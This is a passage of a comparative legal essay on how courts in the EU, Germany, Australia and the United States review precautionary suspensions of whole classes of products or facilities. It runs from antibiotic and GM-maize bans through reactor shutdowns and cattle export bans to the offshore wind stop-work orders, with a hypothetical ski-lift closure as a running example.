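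A court would not run this calculation itself. Judges normally leave engineering judgments like the starting figure to the agency, and a judge who replaced 10% with 2% because one lift "proves nothing" would be substituting her own view. But she can use the calculation to decide what to check, namely whether the agency gave a reason for thinking the fault was plausible in the other units before the accident, and whether it dealt with any inspections it already had. If the agency ignored twenty clean reports it held, it failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, whatever the true probability.

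She would also have to decide which event the statute requires to be likely. Section 39.5 is about whether the *condition* is likely to exist in other units, and 31% probably falls short of that if "likely" means more likely than not. Other statutes are about harm, which is much less likely. Under the same assumptions, the chance of another failure on the remaining 59 lifts over the six months a closure would last is about 1.1% after one failure, and about 0.3% after the clean inspections. Whether a 1.1% chance justifies closing them depends on the statute's danger threshold.

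## Precaution and proportionality in European and Australian courts

If the ski-lift owner ran her lift in Europe or Australia, she could accept that the agency had good evidence of danger and still argue that closing every lift went further than the danger required. American law does not offer this argument in the same form. Courts test it under the principle of proportionality, asking whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a milder one would have worked as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. In the European Union (EU), the agency could also rely on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have settled whether it is real.

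### Acting before proof

European farmers used to give healthy animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. By the 1990s many scientists feared that this practice bred resistant bacteria, which could pass to people and make related medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council, where member states' governments vote on EU law, withdrew the authorisation of four such antibiotics. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Pfizer sued, supported by two Spanish associations of pig and cattle farmers, and lost in the Court of First Instance in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), usually cited in English as *Pfizer v Council*.

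Researchers had found bacteria resistant to virginiamycin in animals and in people but had not established how often resistance passed from one to the other. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, whose government had already banned it. The judges still upheld the withdrawal. They did not require "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a journal article on the court's case law. But they said that a preventive measure could not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". An authority must first assess how likely and how serious the harm would be.

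A lift agency could probably pass this test with one broken grip, a sample of the steel and an engineer's rough estimate of how many other grips came from the same foundry. It could not pass by saying only that any lift might fall.

The Council had also overruled its own scientific committee. The judges accepted this because the Council had given scientific reasons comparable in weight to the committee's, drawing partly on findings in the committee's report. Interior might have met the same standard in 2010 if it had explained why it wanted a wider drilling halt than its engineers did.

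The judges were deferential on proportionality and would have struck down the withdrawal only if it was manifestly inappropriate. They noted that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, though at a higher cost. Pfizer also argued that it was entitled to expect its authorisation to last, but the court rejected this and all its other claims, according to a case summary by UNEP, the United Nations environment agency.

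### Why authorised maize needs stronger evidence

MON 810 is a maize that Monsanto genetically modified to resist certain insect larvae. The European Commission authorised its sale in 1998. In December 2007 France suspended use of the seed, and in February 2008 it prohibited planting until the EU had decided whether to renew the authorisation. Monsanto, other seed companies and maize growers sued. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then asked the EU's highest court what evidence France needed to justify these measures.

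Article 34 of the EU regulation on genetically modified food allows emergency measures where it is "evident" that an authorised product is "likely to constitute a serious risk" to health or the environment. The Court of Justice of the European Union read those words strictly in *Monsanto and Others* (2011). A member state must show a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment, using new evidence based on reliable scientific data. Its risk assessment need only be "as complete as possible" in the circumstances, but it must also show urgency.

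France also had to inform the Commission of an emergency measure no later than when it adopted it. According to the French government's own dates, it published the first order on December 6, 2007, and notified the Commission on February 9, 2008. The Conseil d'État annulled the French measures in November 2011. France banned the maize again the following March, and in August 2013 the Conseil d'État annulled that ban too, because the government still had not shown the required risk.

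Italy tried to rely on precaution instead. In April 2013 it sent the Commission studies by two Italian research institutes and asked for an emergency ban on growing MON 810. The Commission replied in May that the studies did not establish an urgent need, and asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, to examine them. Italy banned cultivation in July without waiting for EFSA's review. In September EFSA found no new scientific evidence in the Italian file that justified the ban. Around that time Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers planted the maize, and Italian prosecutors charged them. The criminal court in Udine asked whether a member state could impose emergency measures based solely on the precautionary principle, which is set out in a separate provision, Article 7 of the EU's general food regulation.

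In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a government could not use the precautionary principle to relax the conditions for emergency measures in Article 34. That article requires an evident and serious risk, whereas Article 7 allows provisional measures once an assessment of the available information has identified the possibility of harm and scientific uncertainty remains. The judges agreed that precaution should inform how courts read the emergency procedure. A member state may act when the Commission has declined to, and may renew its measure until the EU decides, as long as it meets the Article 34 conditions.

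The judges explained the difference by what each rule covers. Article 7 applies to all food, including products that no authority has ever assessed, while Article 34 applies only to products that have been through an EU safety assessment. On this point they followed the *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2017), the advice that a member of the court gives before it rules. The reasoning makes sense as a matter of evidence, because an authorisation records that experts looked for a danger and did not find a serious one. A regulator who reverses it therefore needs something those experts did not have. In the lift calculation, one failure was much weaker evidence of a shared fault for engineers who had started with a low estimate of its probability, and a careful authorisation is a reason to start with a low estimate.

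That argument weakens if the authorisation is old or the assessors never considered the way the product failed. The Court of Justice asked for new evidence, and an accident is new evidence. A regulator who suspends a class after a disaster is therefore in a better position than Italy, which had no accident and relied on studies that EFSA thought added nothing.

The higher standard is not a general rule of EU law either. Virginiamycin was also authorised, as the headnote reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) shows, and the Council could withdraw the authorisation on precautionary grounds. The difference lies partly in the wording of the statutes and partly in who was acting. In *Pfizer* the EU's institutions reversed their own decision, while in the maize cases one country departed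 from a decision that applied to every member state. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) attributes the *Fidenato* result to pre-emption, meaning that EU rules had already settled the matter and left national governments little room. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*, a scholarly comment on the case, likewise sees an intention to keep risk management under EU control. Lawyers should therefore be careful about citing these judgments against an EU-wide suspension. A regulator acting under another statute, such as the EU AI Act, would have to start from that statute's wording.

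Since 2015 an EU directive has also allowed member states to ban the growing of authorised genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. A government that opposes the maize on those grounds no longer has to claim an emergency to ban it.

### Germany closes its oldest reactors

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany had 17 reactors and had suffered no accident. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors, those started up by the end of 1980, for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all 17.

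German states supervise reactors on behalf of the federal government. On March 16 the federal environment ministry asked them to issue the orders. Two days later Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut down Biblis A, a reactor on the Rhine, and not to restart Biblis B, which was already offline for maintenance.

The order relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows the supervisor to stop a plant temporarily and to end a condition that breaches the law or the licence, or from which radiation could endanger life, health or property. Nobody alleged that RWE had broken its licence. The federal ministry argued that a suspicion of danger was enough, and that Fukushima had created one by showing that events could exceed a plant's design assumptions.

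The ministry relied on an unusual theory of shared fault, that the designers of Biblis and Fukushima might have made the same mistake in method by underestimating rare events. It did not claim that the plants had the same parts, and could not have, because Fukushima used boiling-water reactors, while both Biblis units and two of the other five reactors that Germany closed were pressurised-water reactors. A shared mistake in method was a serious possibility, but it applied to all 17 reactors, so the ministry needed a further reason to think that the seven oldest were worse.

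RWE sued on April 1. By the time the Hessian Administrative Court ruled, on February 27, 2013, the three months had long passed and the German parliament had ended the oldest reactors' right to operate. RWE wanted a declaration that the orders had been unlawful so that it could claim damages, and it won on two kinds of grounds.

One flaw in the order was procedural. German law normally requires an authority to let a company comment before issuing an order against it, and Hesse had not asked RWE. An authority may skip this step when delay would be dangerous, but the court did not accept that Hesse could do so here. A hearing would probably have taken days, and it would have let RWE explain how Biblis differed from Fukushima or from the other old plants.

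The court's other ground concerned the danger itself. It held that Hesse had not properly established the conditions of section 19(3) for Biblis. Hesse had also failed to use its discretion correctly, since a supervisor who finds a danger must still decide whether shutting the plant is the right response. These faults are harder to repair than a missed hearing, because an authority can hold the hearing and issue the same order again, but it cannot make up for a lack of evidence about the plant by improving its procedure.

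Hesse might have found some evidence if it had looked. In May 2011 the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the federal government, reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. It also found no proof that four of the oldest reactors, including both at Biblis, could withstand the crash of even a small aircraft. An order based on that weakness would have fitted the class better. But it would have had little to do with Fukushima, and RWE could have asked why a weakness dating from the 1970s suddenly required a shutdown in March.

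Hesse asked the Federal Administrative Court for leave to appeal, which the court refused in December 2013. The refusal made the ruling final without producing a national interpretation of section 19(3). When a judgment rests on several independent grounds, a German appellant needs a reason for leave on each of them, so the missed hearing alone could have been enough for the court to refuse. The finding on danger is therefore the view of one state's highest administrative court, and a court elsewhere in Germany could disagree with it.

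In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court reached a very different result about the statute that permanently closed the reactors. It held that parliament could rely on Fukushima to speed up the end of nuclear power even without any new finding of danger in Germany, but that the legislature owed some operators compensation for losses it had not covered. Parliament may therefore change how much risk the country accepts, while a supervisor applying section 19(3) must make the findings parliament has already required.

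RWE's decision to sue also mattered for damages. E.ON and EnBW, which ran other reactors on the list, had complied without challenging their orders. They later claimed several hundred million euros together, but courts in Hanover and Bonn rejected the claims in 2016, largely because the companies could have prevented the loss by suing in 2011. RWE had claimed about €235 million but dropped the case as part of a wider settlement with the federal government over nuclear waste.

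### Australia's cattle ban

On May 30, 2011, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed footage of workers in Indonesian slaughterhouses treating Australian cattle with great cruelty, which immediately angered the public. Australia had exported nearly 520,000 live cattle to Indonesia the year before, worth about $400 million, and more than 350 Indonesian slaughterhouses handled them.

On June 2 the Minister for Agriculture, Joe Ludwig, prohibited exports to 12 named facilities, for which the animal charity RSPCA had given him film and an assessment. He could still approve exports to any of the 12 once he was satisfied that it met, or soon would meet, the welfare code of the World Organisation for Animal Health. On June 7 he prohibited all livestock exports to Indonesia for six months, under an order that gave him no power to make exceptions. He repealed that order on July 6, when a new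 system for tracing cattle through to slaughter came in.

Brett Cattle, a family company with about 17,300 cattle in the Northern Territory, sued on behalf of everyone who had lost business. It won in *Brett Cattle Company Pty Ltd v Minister for Agriculture* (2020), decided by Justice Steven Rares of the Federal Court of Australia. The statute gave the minister very wide power to make orders, including absolute prohibitions, and set no danger threshold. Rares nevertheless held that Parliament had not meant the minister to use the power unreasonably, and he tested the order for proportionality in three steps.

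The judge found the ban suitable because stopping the trade for a while could help the minister build a system that would protect the animals. But the ban failed the next step because the minister had an equally effective and less restrictive option that was "obvious and compelling". He had written a power to make exceptions into his own order five days earlier.

An industry leader had also told the minister on June 2 that about five Indonesian abattoirs could meet the code very quickly and about 25 within roughly two weeks. Exporters estimated that about 40% of the trade could continue. Elders, one of the largest exporters, ran its own feedlot and abattoir in Indonesia, and the minister had no information suggesting a realistic risk that its cattle would end up anywhere else.

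The government replied that only about ten of Indonesia's hundreds of abattoirs met the code, and that no official system yet existed for tracking an animal to one of them. Until the government had built the system, nobody could prove compliance with it. Rares called this argument circular. An exceptions clause would have let an exporter try to satisfy the minister without obliging him to approve any shipment. He could have checked the exporter's claims and refused if they were false. Rares also thought it unrealistic to demand a system from which no animal could escape.

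The ban also failed the last step because it placed a heavy burden on exporters whose business posed no risk to the animals. Rares added that it was oddly narrow, since exports to every other country could continue regardless of what happened to the cattle there.

The ruling is persuasive on the missing exceptions clause, though the court may have understated how hard it is to check a claim of safety. The minister's department had warned him that a targeted ban would need continuous monitoring and the cooperation of foreign governments. The first ship under the new system did not leave until August 10, five weeks after he lifted the ban. This suggests that exporters might have shipped fewer cattle in June under an exceptions clause than they hoped. It does not justify leaving the clause out, because a clause that nobody can yet use places almost no burden on the regulator.

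Rares also found that the minister had committed misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an invalid official act and a guilty state of mind, which can be recklessness. On June 5 the minister had asked what compensation the government might owe for a temporary ban, so he knew that the order might be defective. He then made it without legal advice on whether he could impose a total ban in that form. He had also arranged for officials to withhold permission to load a cattle ship so that the ban would apply to its cargo. He gave no evidence at the trial, and Rares inferred that he had not cared whether the order was valid.

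Without that finding, the exporters would have won a declaration but probably no money. A minister who made the same order after taking careful advice might have lost on validity but owed nothing. American companies usually cannot recover money in such cases, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows suits for relief "other than money damages".

*Key takeaways for government decision makers following the decision in Brett Cattle*, by Pattison, Lawrence and Vieceli, reports that the government accepted liability and did not appeal, although it said it disagreed with some of the ruling's principles. No higher court has therefore reviewed those principles. *Government decision makers should think twice before jumping on the ban-wagon*, by the Australian law firm Maddocks, notes that such challenges rarely succeed and suggests that the judgment may make them easier. Later judges may be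 more cautious. In a 2013 case about a city by-law, two High Court justices preferred to ask only whether a measure was so unreasonable that it fell outside the statute, which is harder for a challenger to show.

### What the exporters have received

The Brett family received nearly A$3 million, according to eFeedLink (2025), an agricultural news service. Hundreds of other claimants were still waiting in June 2025. In 2022, the federal government had offered about A$215 million to settle the case, but the two sides did not agree.

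The delay comes from a question the 2020 trial left open. Rares (2020) noted in his final orders that, for the other claims, he had not decided how many cattle Indonesia would have taken in 2011 and 2012 or what its import quotas would have been. The parties later agreed that, with an exceptions clause in place from about June 10, Australia would have exported 88,000 more cattle in 2011. The exporters said they had also lost sales in 2012 and 2013 because Indonesia reacted to the ban by cutting its quotas.

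They lost that argument after a 12-day trial and again on appeal on May 15, 2026. According to *Brett Cattle Company Pty Ltd v Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry* (Colvin, Stewart and Anderson, 2026), Indonesia adopted a plan in January 2010 to become self-sufficient in beef and started restricting imports then. Imports fell by 31% in 2010, from a peak of about 751,000 in 2009, more than a year before the broadcast. The quota for 2012, set six months after the ban, was 283,000.

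At the average value of the 2010 trade, about $770 a head, 88,000 cattle would have been worth roughly $68 million. Actual damages will differ because some owners sold their cattle elsewhere, others paid to keep them, and interest has accrued since 2011. The amount at stake may explain why the dispute over later years mattered so much. AgForce (2026), which represents Queensland farmers, said on the day of the ruling that producers would keep seeking compensation.

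### Must the order leave room for safe members?

Suppose the ski-lift agency closes all sixty lifts, and twenty of them have a second grip that would hold if the first failed. The courts in each legal system would rule differently on a challenge by the owners of those twenty.

In Australia, on Rares's reasoning, the agency would have to include a power to make exceptions unless it could show that the power would undermine its aim. The owners would then have to prove to the agency that they should get an exception. Rares did not say that the minister had to identify the safe exporters himself, and the agency could still start by closing every lift.

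Under Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law, precautionary measures must be "no more restrictive of trade than is required", and the law's emergency provisions allow authorities to impose special conditions instead of a suspension. But courts largely leave the choice to the authorities. In March 1996, after scientists linked a fatal brain disease in people to BSE, or mad cow disease, the Commission banned exports of all British beef, even though many herds had never had a case. Britain challenged the ban as disproportionate, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 1998, mainly because so much about the disease and its transmission was uncertain.

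German law relies more on a hearing and a finding of danger than on exceptions. An owner is entitled to make her case before the agency closes her lift, unless there is real urgency, and the agency must have grounds for suspecting danger at that lift. If the second grip removes the suspicion, the agency cannot close the lift under a provision like section 19(3). This protects her more than an Australian exceptions clause would, because it applies before she loses any business. It also gives the regulator more work in the first days after an accident, when it has the least time.

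American law comes closest to the Australian answer when the agency has used exceptions before. Under *State Farm*, an agency must consider obvious alternatives, which Judge Feldman thought Interior had not done in *Hornbeck*. An agency that gives a reason can usually refuse to make exceptions. The D.C. Circuit said in *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969) that an agency's freedom to use general rules is closely linked to a "safety valve" for special cases, but the Supreme Court said in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981) that not every rule needs one. The Federal Aviation Administration lets owners propose other ways of meeting a directive because its own regulations provide for it. The D.C. Circuit declined to block a rule that excluded lorry drivers with clean records.

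| Legal system | Must the order leave room for safe members? | When a member can make its case |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, under *Brett Cattle* | Yes, if exceptions would not undermine the aim | After the order, by applying to the regulator |
| Germany, under the Biblis ruling | The regulator needs grounds for suspecting danger at each plant | Before the order, unless there is real urgency |
| European Union | Only if a ban without exceptions would be manifestly inappropriate | Depends on the statute |
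| United States | No general duty, but the regulator must address obvious narrower options | Through a waiver, if the agency offers one, or in court |

An exceptions clause helps only members whose claims somebody can check. Australia had already set up such checks for its exports to Egypt, which it stopped after a 2006 broadcast about cruelty there. It later resumed them through a closed system in which each animal carried a tag and went to approved facilities at one port. The EU similarly reopened British beef exports in 1998, starting with Northern Ireland, which had a computer database that could trace each animal and show that its herd had been free of BSE.

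## Speed, secret evidence and expiry

An exceptions clause helps an owner only after the agency has closed her lift, and she may object that the agency should have heard her before closing it. In the United States, that objection rests on the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which bars the government from taking property without fair procedure and usually requires a hearing first.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered emergency shutdowns under a 1977 strip-mining statute. A federal inspector had to stop work at a mine if conditions there created an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The order could run for 30 days before a hearing. A federal judge in Virginia had thought that this denied due process, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining &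 Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that officials may act first when "swift action is necessary to protect the public health and safety". It relied on the statute's objective criteria, which limited what an inspector could do, and on the mine operator's right to a quick decision on temporary relief.

Under the scheme in *Hodel*, the inspector had visited the mine he was closing. An agency that closes sixty lifts after one accident has not inspected most of them. *Hodel* allows it to act before holding a hearing, but doesn't supply the missing evidence connecting the broken lift to the others.

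The agency may not owe each owner a hearing if it writes the closure as a general rule. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle each taxpayer to be heard when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. An owner who wants a hearing therefore has to argue that the agency decided something about her particular lift, such as how well she maintained it.

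### Skipping public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Section 553(b)(B) lets the agency skip this step if it finds "good cause" to think that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publishes its reasons with the rule. Agencies often take comments afterwards. For example, the Office of Surface Mining's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation; Interim and Permanent Program Regulations* (1982) put an interim rule on stopping unpermitted mines into effect on April 29 and accepted comments until June 1.

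To skip public comment for good cause, an agency needs evidence of urgency as well as danger. In 1995, after a series of fatal accidents, the Ninth Circuit let the FAA impose emergency safety rules on all air-tour operators in Hawaii without prior comment. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the FCC had skipped comment because it feared that a fund for captioned telephones would run out of money. The D.C. Circuit gave no deference to the FCC's claim of good cause and rejected it because the agency had made no factual findings showing that the threat was real.

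This makes *Sorenson* awkward for a regulator used to deference on technical matters. A judge might accept the lift engineers' estimate that other grips could crack and still decide for herself that the agency had time to ask the owners about it. The agency's best answer is that people will ride the lifts during a comment period, but that answer is weaker if the agency waited two months after the accident to act.

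### Blocking an order while the case continues

An owner who sues in December cannot wait a year for judgment, so the first ruling is usually about interim relief. The Supreme Court set the usual test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), with the same four parts Judge Feldman applied in the drilling case: the likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, the balance of hardship and the public interest. In suits against the government, courts generally treat the last two as one.

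In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm as enough. The justices required that harm be likely, and they lifted the disputed limits because senior officers had explained in detail how they would impair training against submarines. Chief Justice Roberts added that military interests "do not always trump other considerations".

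Courts generally do not treat lost revenue as irreparable harm, but they recognise exceptions. Judge Feldman counted losses that were hard to value. The D.C. Circuit held in *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985) that a financial loss counts as irreparable when it threatens the existence of the business. Some courts also count losses that a company can never recover because the government is immune from damages claims. On that view, the American rule against damages improves a ski-lift owner's chances of an injunction at the start of a case, though it leaves her worse off in the end than the Australian cattle exporters.

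But someone may die if the judge reopens the lifts. That harm is also irreparable, and it falls on people who are not in court. A judge who thinks the agency explained itself badly may still hesitate, because a badly explained order can be correct, and the interim test allows her to leave it in place. Even at final judgment, the D.C. Circuit sometimes returns a flawed decision to the agency without cancelling it, after considering how serious the flaw is and how much disruption cancelling would cause. An agency that loses over its explanation should ask for this. Judge Feldman faulted Interior for not doing so in the drilling case.

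Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act also allows a court to postpone the effective date of an agency's action while the case is pending, to prevent irreparable injury. Judges generally apply the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction. Unlike an injunction, which bars officials from certain actions, a section 705 stay suspends the legal force of the agency's order.

That difference has mattered more since *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025). Several judges had blocked President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship for everyone in the country, including people who had not sued. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If one ski-lift owner wins an injunction, the other fifty-eight undamaged lifts can stay closed until their owners sue too.

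Complete relief for one company sometimes helps others too. Hornbeck supplied drilling rigs but did not drill, so an injunction that let only Hornbeck work would have been useless unless its customers could also drill.

The justices left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court cancel an agency's action for everyone, and lower courts have continued to do so. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ruled in *New York v. Trump* on a challenge by 17 states, the District of Columbia and a trade group to a halt on all new federal permits for wind energy. The court cancelled the halt instead of only protecting the plaintiffs, according to Mondaq's *White House Efforts To Kill The Offshore Wind Industry Fare Poorly*.

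How an agency writes its orders can affect how far relief reaches. A stay of one rule closing all sixty lifts may reopen all of them, but if the agency closes each lift by separate letter, a stay of one letter reopens only that lift.

### Five wind farms and a classified assessment

On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management suspended construction of five wind farms off the East Coast for 90 days, using separate letters. No turbine accident prompted the orders. Interior's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) attributes them to risks that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had identified in classified reports. The only risk Interior described publicly was interference with radar.

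According to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success In U.S. Courts* (2026), BOEM relied on its power to suspend a wind lease under 30 CFR 585.417(b) and argued that courts should not second-guess classified judgments. All five developers sued and won preliminary injunctions. The rulings in the table come from Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Offshore Wind* (2026), and the information on how much each developer had built comes from *Five for Five* (2026), a comparison of the cases by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

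| Project | Built by December 2025 | Judge and date of injunction | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind (Rhode Island) | 87% | Lamberth, January 12 | 21 |
| Empire Wind (New York) | 60% | Nichols, January 15 | 24 |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Almost 70% | Walker, January 16 | 25 |
| Vineyard Wind 1 (Massachusetts) | 95% | Murphy, January 27 | 36 |
| Sunrise Wind (New York) | 45% | Lamberth, February 2 | 42 |

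In each case the government offered the judge a sealed declaration from the Department of War to read without the developer's lawyers seeing it. In its own motion against the Sunrise Wind order, State of New York (2026) said that it had asked that a state lawyer with security clearance be allowed to see the material, and that the two sides had not resolved that request.

Judges who had the secret evidence still found the stop-work orders inadequate. Judge Royce Lamberth said that pointing to "purportedly new classified information" did not adequately explain why BOEM had stopped all work on Sunrise Wind, according to E&E News' *Trump hit with 5th straight loss in offshore wind fight*. Judge Jamar Walker noticed inconsistencies between the government's sealed and public evidence, as Troutman Pepper Locke reports. Judge Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, faulted the government for not answering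 important points in Empire Wind's filings, according to PBS News' *Judge clears way for New York offshore wind project*.

The judges could identify the main flaw without revealing any secret evidence. The government's concern was about turbines in operation, but BOEM had stopped construction and let finished turbines keep running, including 44 of the 62 at Vineyard Wind. Judge Brian Murphy called this "irrational". BOEM might have argued that every new turbine would add to the radar interference, while shutting down existing ones would reduce the region's electricity supply. That would have been a reason to treat them differently, but it would not have explained why the agency could not discuss radar fixes with developers while they kept building.

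The suspension order, which Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2026) quote, dates the new military assessment to November 2025, about a month before the order. Several judges inferred from this gap that the danger was less urgent than BOEM claimed. An agency may need a month to review a classified report, but it then has to explain why it could not have given the developers a few days to respond.

Several judges also noted that the five orders were nearly identical. Radar interference depends on where turbines stand and which radars are nearby, and the government had already agreed on measures to reduce it at individual projects. As in the shared-fault problem, BOEM had information about a type of risk, but its papers did little to show how that risk arose at each site.

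Secret evidence has persuaded courts in other cases. After the September 11 attacks, the FAA adopted a rule without prior public comment. It took away the certificates of pilots whom another agency considered security threats. Two Saudi pilots challenged the rule in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). The D.C. Circuit agreed that the FAA had good cause to skip comment, read the classified file in private and held that substantial evidence supported the decisions. That file concerned two named people, while the wind developers faced a general assessment that BOEM had applied to five very different sites.

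President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind-farm sites near a Navy training area in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Four of the five offshore developers also made due process claims, but the judges ruled only under the Administrative Procedure Act. A government that relies on secret evidence should therefore expect to disclose what it can and to give a public reason that at least fits its order.

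The government also argued that the developers' losses were purely financial and that they could sue later for breach of their leases. The developers described harms that would be hard to compensate with damages. Empire Wind told the court that it would probably have to end the project if construction did not resume by January 16, because it depended on scarce vessels, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum*. Judge Nichols ruled on January 15. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Department of the Interior*, Walker (2026) stayed the suspension, barred officials from enforcing it, and required a bond of only $100 from the developer.

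Critics suspected that security was an excuse, since Trump had openly opposed wind power. Vanguardia's *Argumentando que es riesgosa para la seguridad de EU, Trump bloquea desarrollo* reports that a senior judge in Washington worried aloud that the argument might be a "pretext". But many of the judges said their rulings did not depend on motive. That makes the injunctions more useful to other industries, because a company can seldom prove an agency's real motive.

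Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said on February 11 that the department would "absolutely" appeal (Offshore, 2026). The government normally has 60 days to do so, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sunrise Wind LLC v. Burgum* listed no notice of appeal by November 8. In October, the Justice Department tried another route and asked a court to send Revolution Wind's original approval back to Interior for review (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*, 2026). The developer had installed the project's last turbine in September.

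Nobody outside the government and the courts knows how strong the classified evidence was. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that a detailed analysis of each site might have produced a different result. The rulings also do not settle how far the offshore statute allows suspensions for national security, which also matters to oil and gas companies.

### When a justification runs out

A suspension that was lawful at first can become unlawful without any change in its wording. The Supreme Court recognised the general idea in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a dispute over emergency rent control in Washington after the First World War. Justice Holmes wrote that a law depending on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases".

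In the lift example, the chance of another collapse within six months if the lifts stayed open was about 1.1% after the first failure and about 0.3% after twenty clean inspections. If a collapse would kill 100 people and the agency values each life at $10 million, a six-month closure avoids an expected loss of about $11 million at first and about $3 million after the inspections. If the closure costs owners and skiers $6 million, the agency could reasonably close the lifts on the first day but would struggle to justify a new six-month closure once it had the inspection results.

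The investigation can also give the agency better evidence than it had on the day of the accident. If it shows that the engineers designed every grip too thin, the lifts can stay closed until the owners replace the grips. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, but for most of that time it knew what was wrong and was waiting for a fix. If the investigation traces the accident to one batch of steel, the agency should let the lifts without that steel reopen.

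The hardest case is an inquiry that ends without finding a cause. On the first day, the agency can justify a suspension by saying that the cause is still unknown and an answer may come soon. Once the inquiry closes, that reason no longer applies. The agency must then either argue that the remaining probability of a shared fault meets the danger threshold or let the lifts run.

Courts have been impatient with pauses that have no end date. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop approving wind projects while they reviewed the permitting system. Interior's formal order lasted 60 days, but the pause continued long after that, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*. When the Massachusetts court ruled that December, the review had lasted ten months and the government could not say when it would finish. The government dropped its appeal in June 2026,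 as The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Ends Appeal to Keep Moratorium on Wind Energy Leases* (2026) reports.

The Pentagon lost a similar case in August 2026. Federal law requires it to check whether tall structures such as wind turbines would interfere with military operations, and gives it 75 days for a preliminary review. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Renewable NW v. Hegseth* (2026), the Pentagon slowed its reviews from August 2025 and stopped them on May 7, 2026. Defence officials said that drone warfare overseas had revealed new threats. Judge Karin Immergut ordered the Pentagon to resume the reviews and told the government's lawyers to ask Congress for any change to the deadlines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Orders US Defense Department to Resume Review of Wind Energy Projects* (2026). The statute did not let the Pentagon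 stop reviewing projects, though new threats may well justify refusing particular ones.

An owner who thinks the reasons for a closure no longer hold may have trouble using a later accident report to challenge the original order, because the report is usually outside that order's record. She can instead ask the agency to lift the closure, attach the report, and sue if it refuses. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a prompt answer with at least brief reasons. If the agency doesn't reply, she can claim unreasonable delay, as Ensco did over its drilling permits. An order that expires on a fixed date spares her this work, because the agency must make a new decision to extend it, on a record that includes what it has learned since.

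### Orders that end before judgment

Expiry dates protect owners from indefinite closures, but they also help agencies avoid final judgments. BOEM's 90-day orders were due to expire on March 22, 2026. In late February, the government asked two judges to pause the Empire and Sunrise lawsuits, saying that its review "may result in a further decision", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum*. Judge Nichols refused because he found later action "too speculative". Even so, the parties in Empire Wind's case were still filing briefs in August, and the Sunrise schedule runs until January 15, 2027, almost ten months after the order's expiry.

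A court normally dismisses a case once nothing remains for it to block, as the Fifth Circuit did with the government's drilling appeal. Challengers face the same risk when an agency lifts an order early, as the US government did with its June 2026 export order against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

An old exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It comes from *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), in which the Supreme Court ruled on a railway regulator's two-year order even though it had already expired. Under the modern test, the action must be too short for a court to review it fully before it ends, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same party will face the same action again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated two years as too short, so a 90-day suspension easily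 meets the first requirement.

Repetition is harder to show after an accident. The ski-lift owner would have to persuade a judge that the agency is reasonably likely to close her lift again, which may depend on another grip breaking somewhere. She has a better chance if she challenges something the agency would do every time, such as claiming the power to close a whole type of lift. Empire Wind and Revolution Wind can show repetition more easily because Interior stopped each of them twice in 2025.

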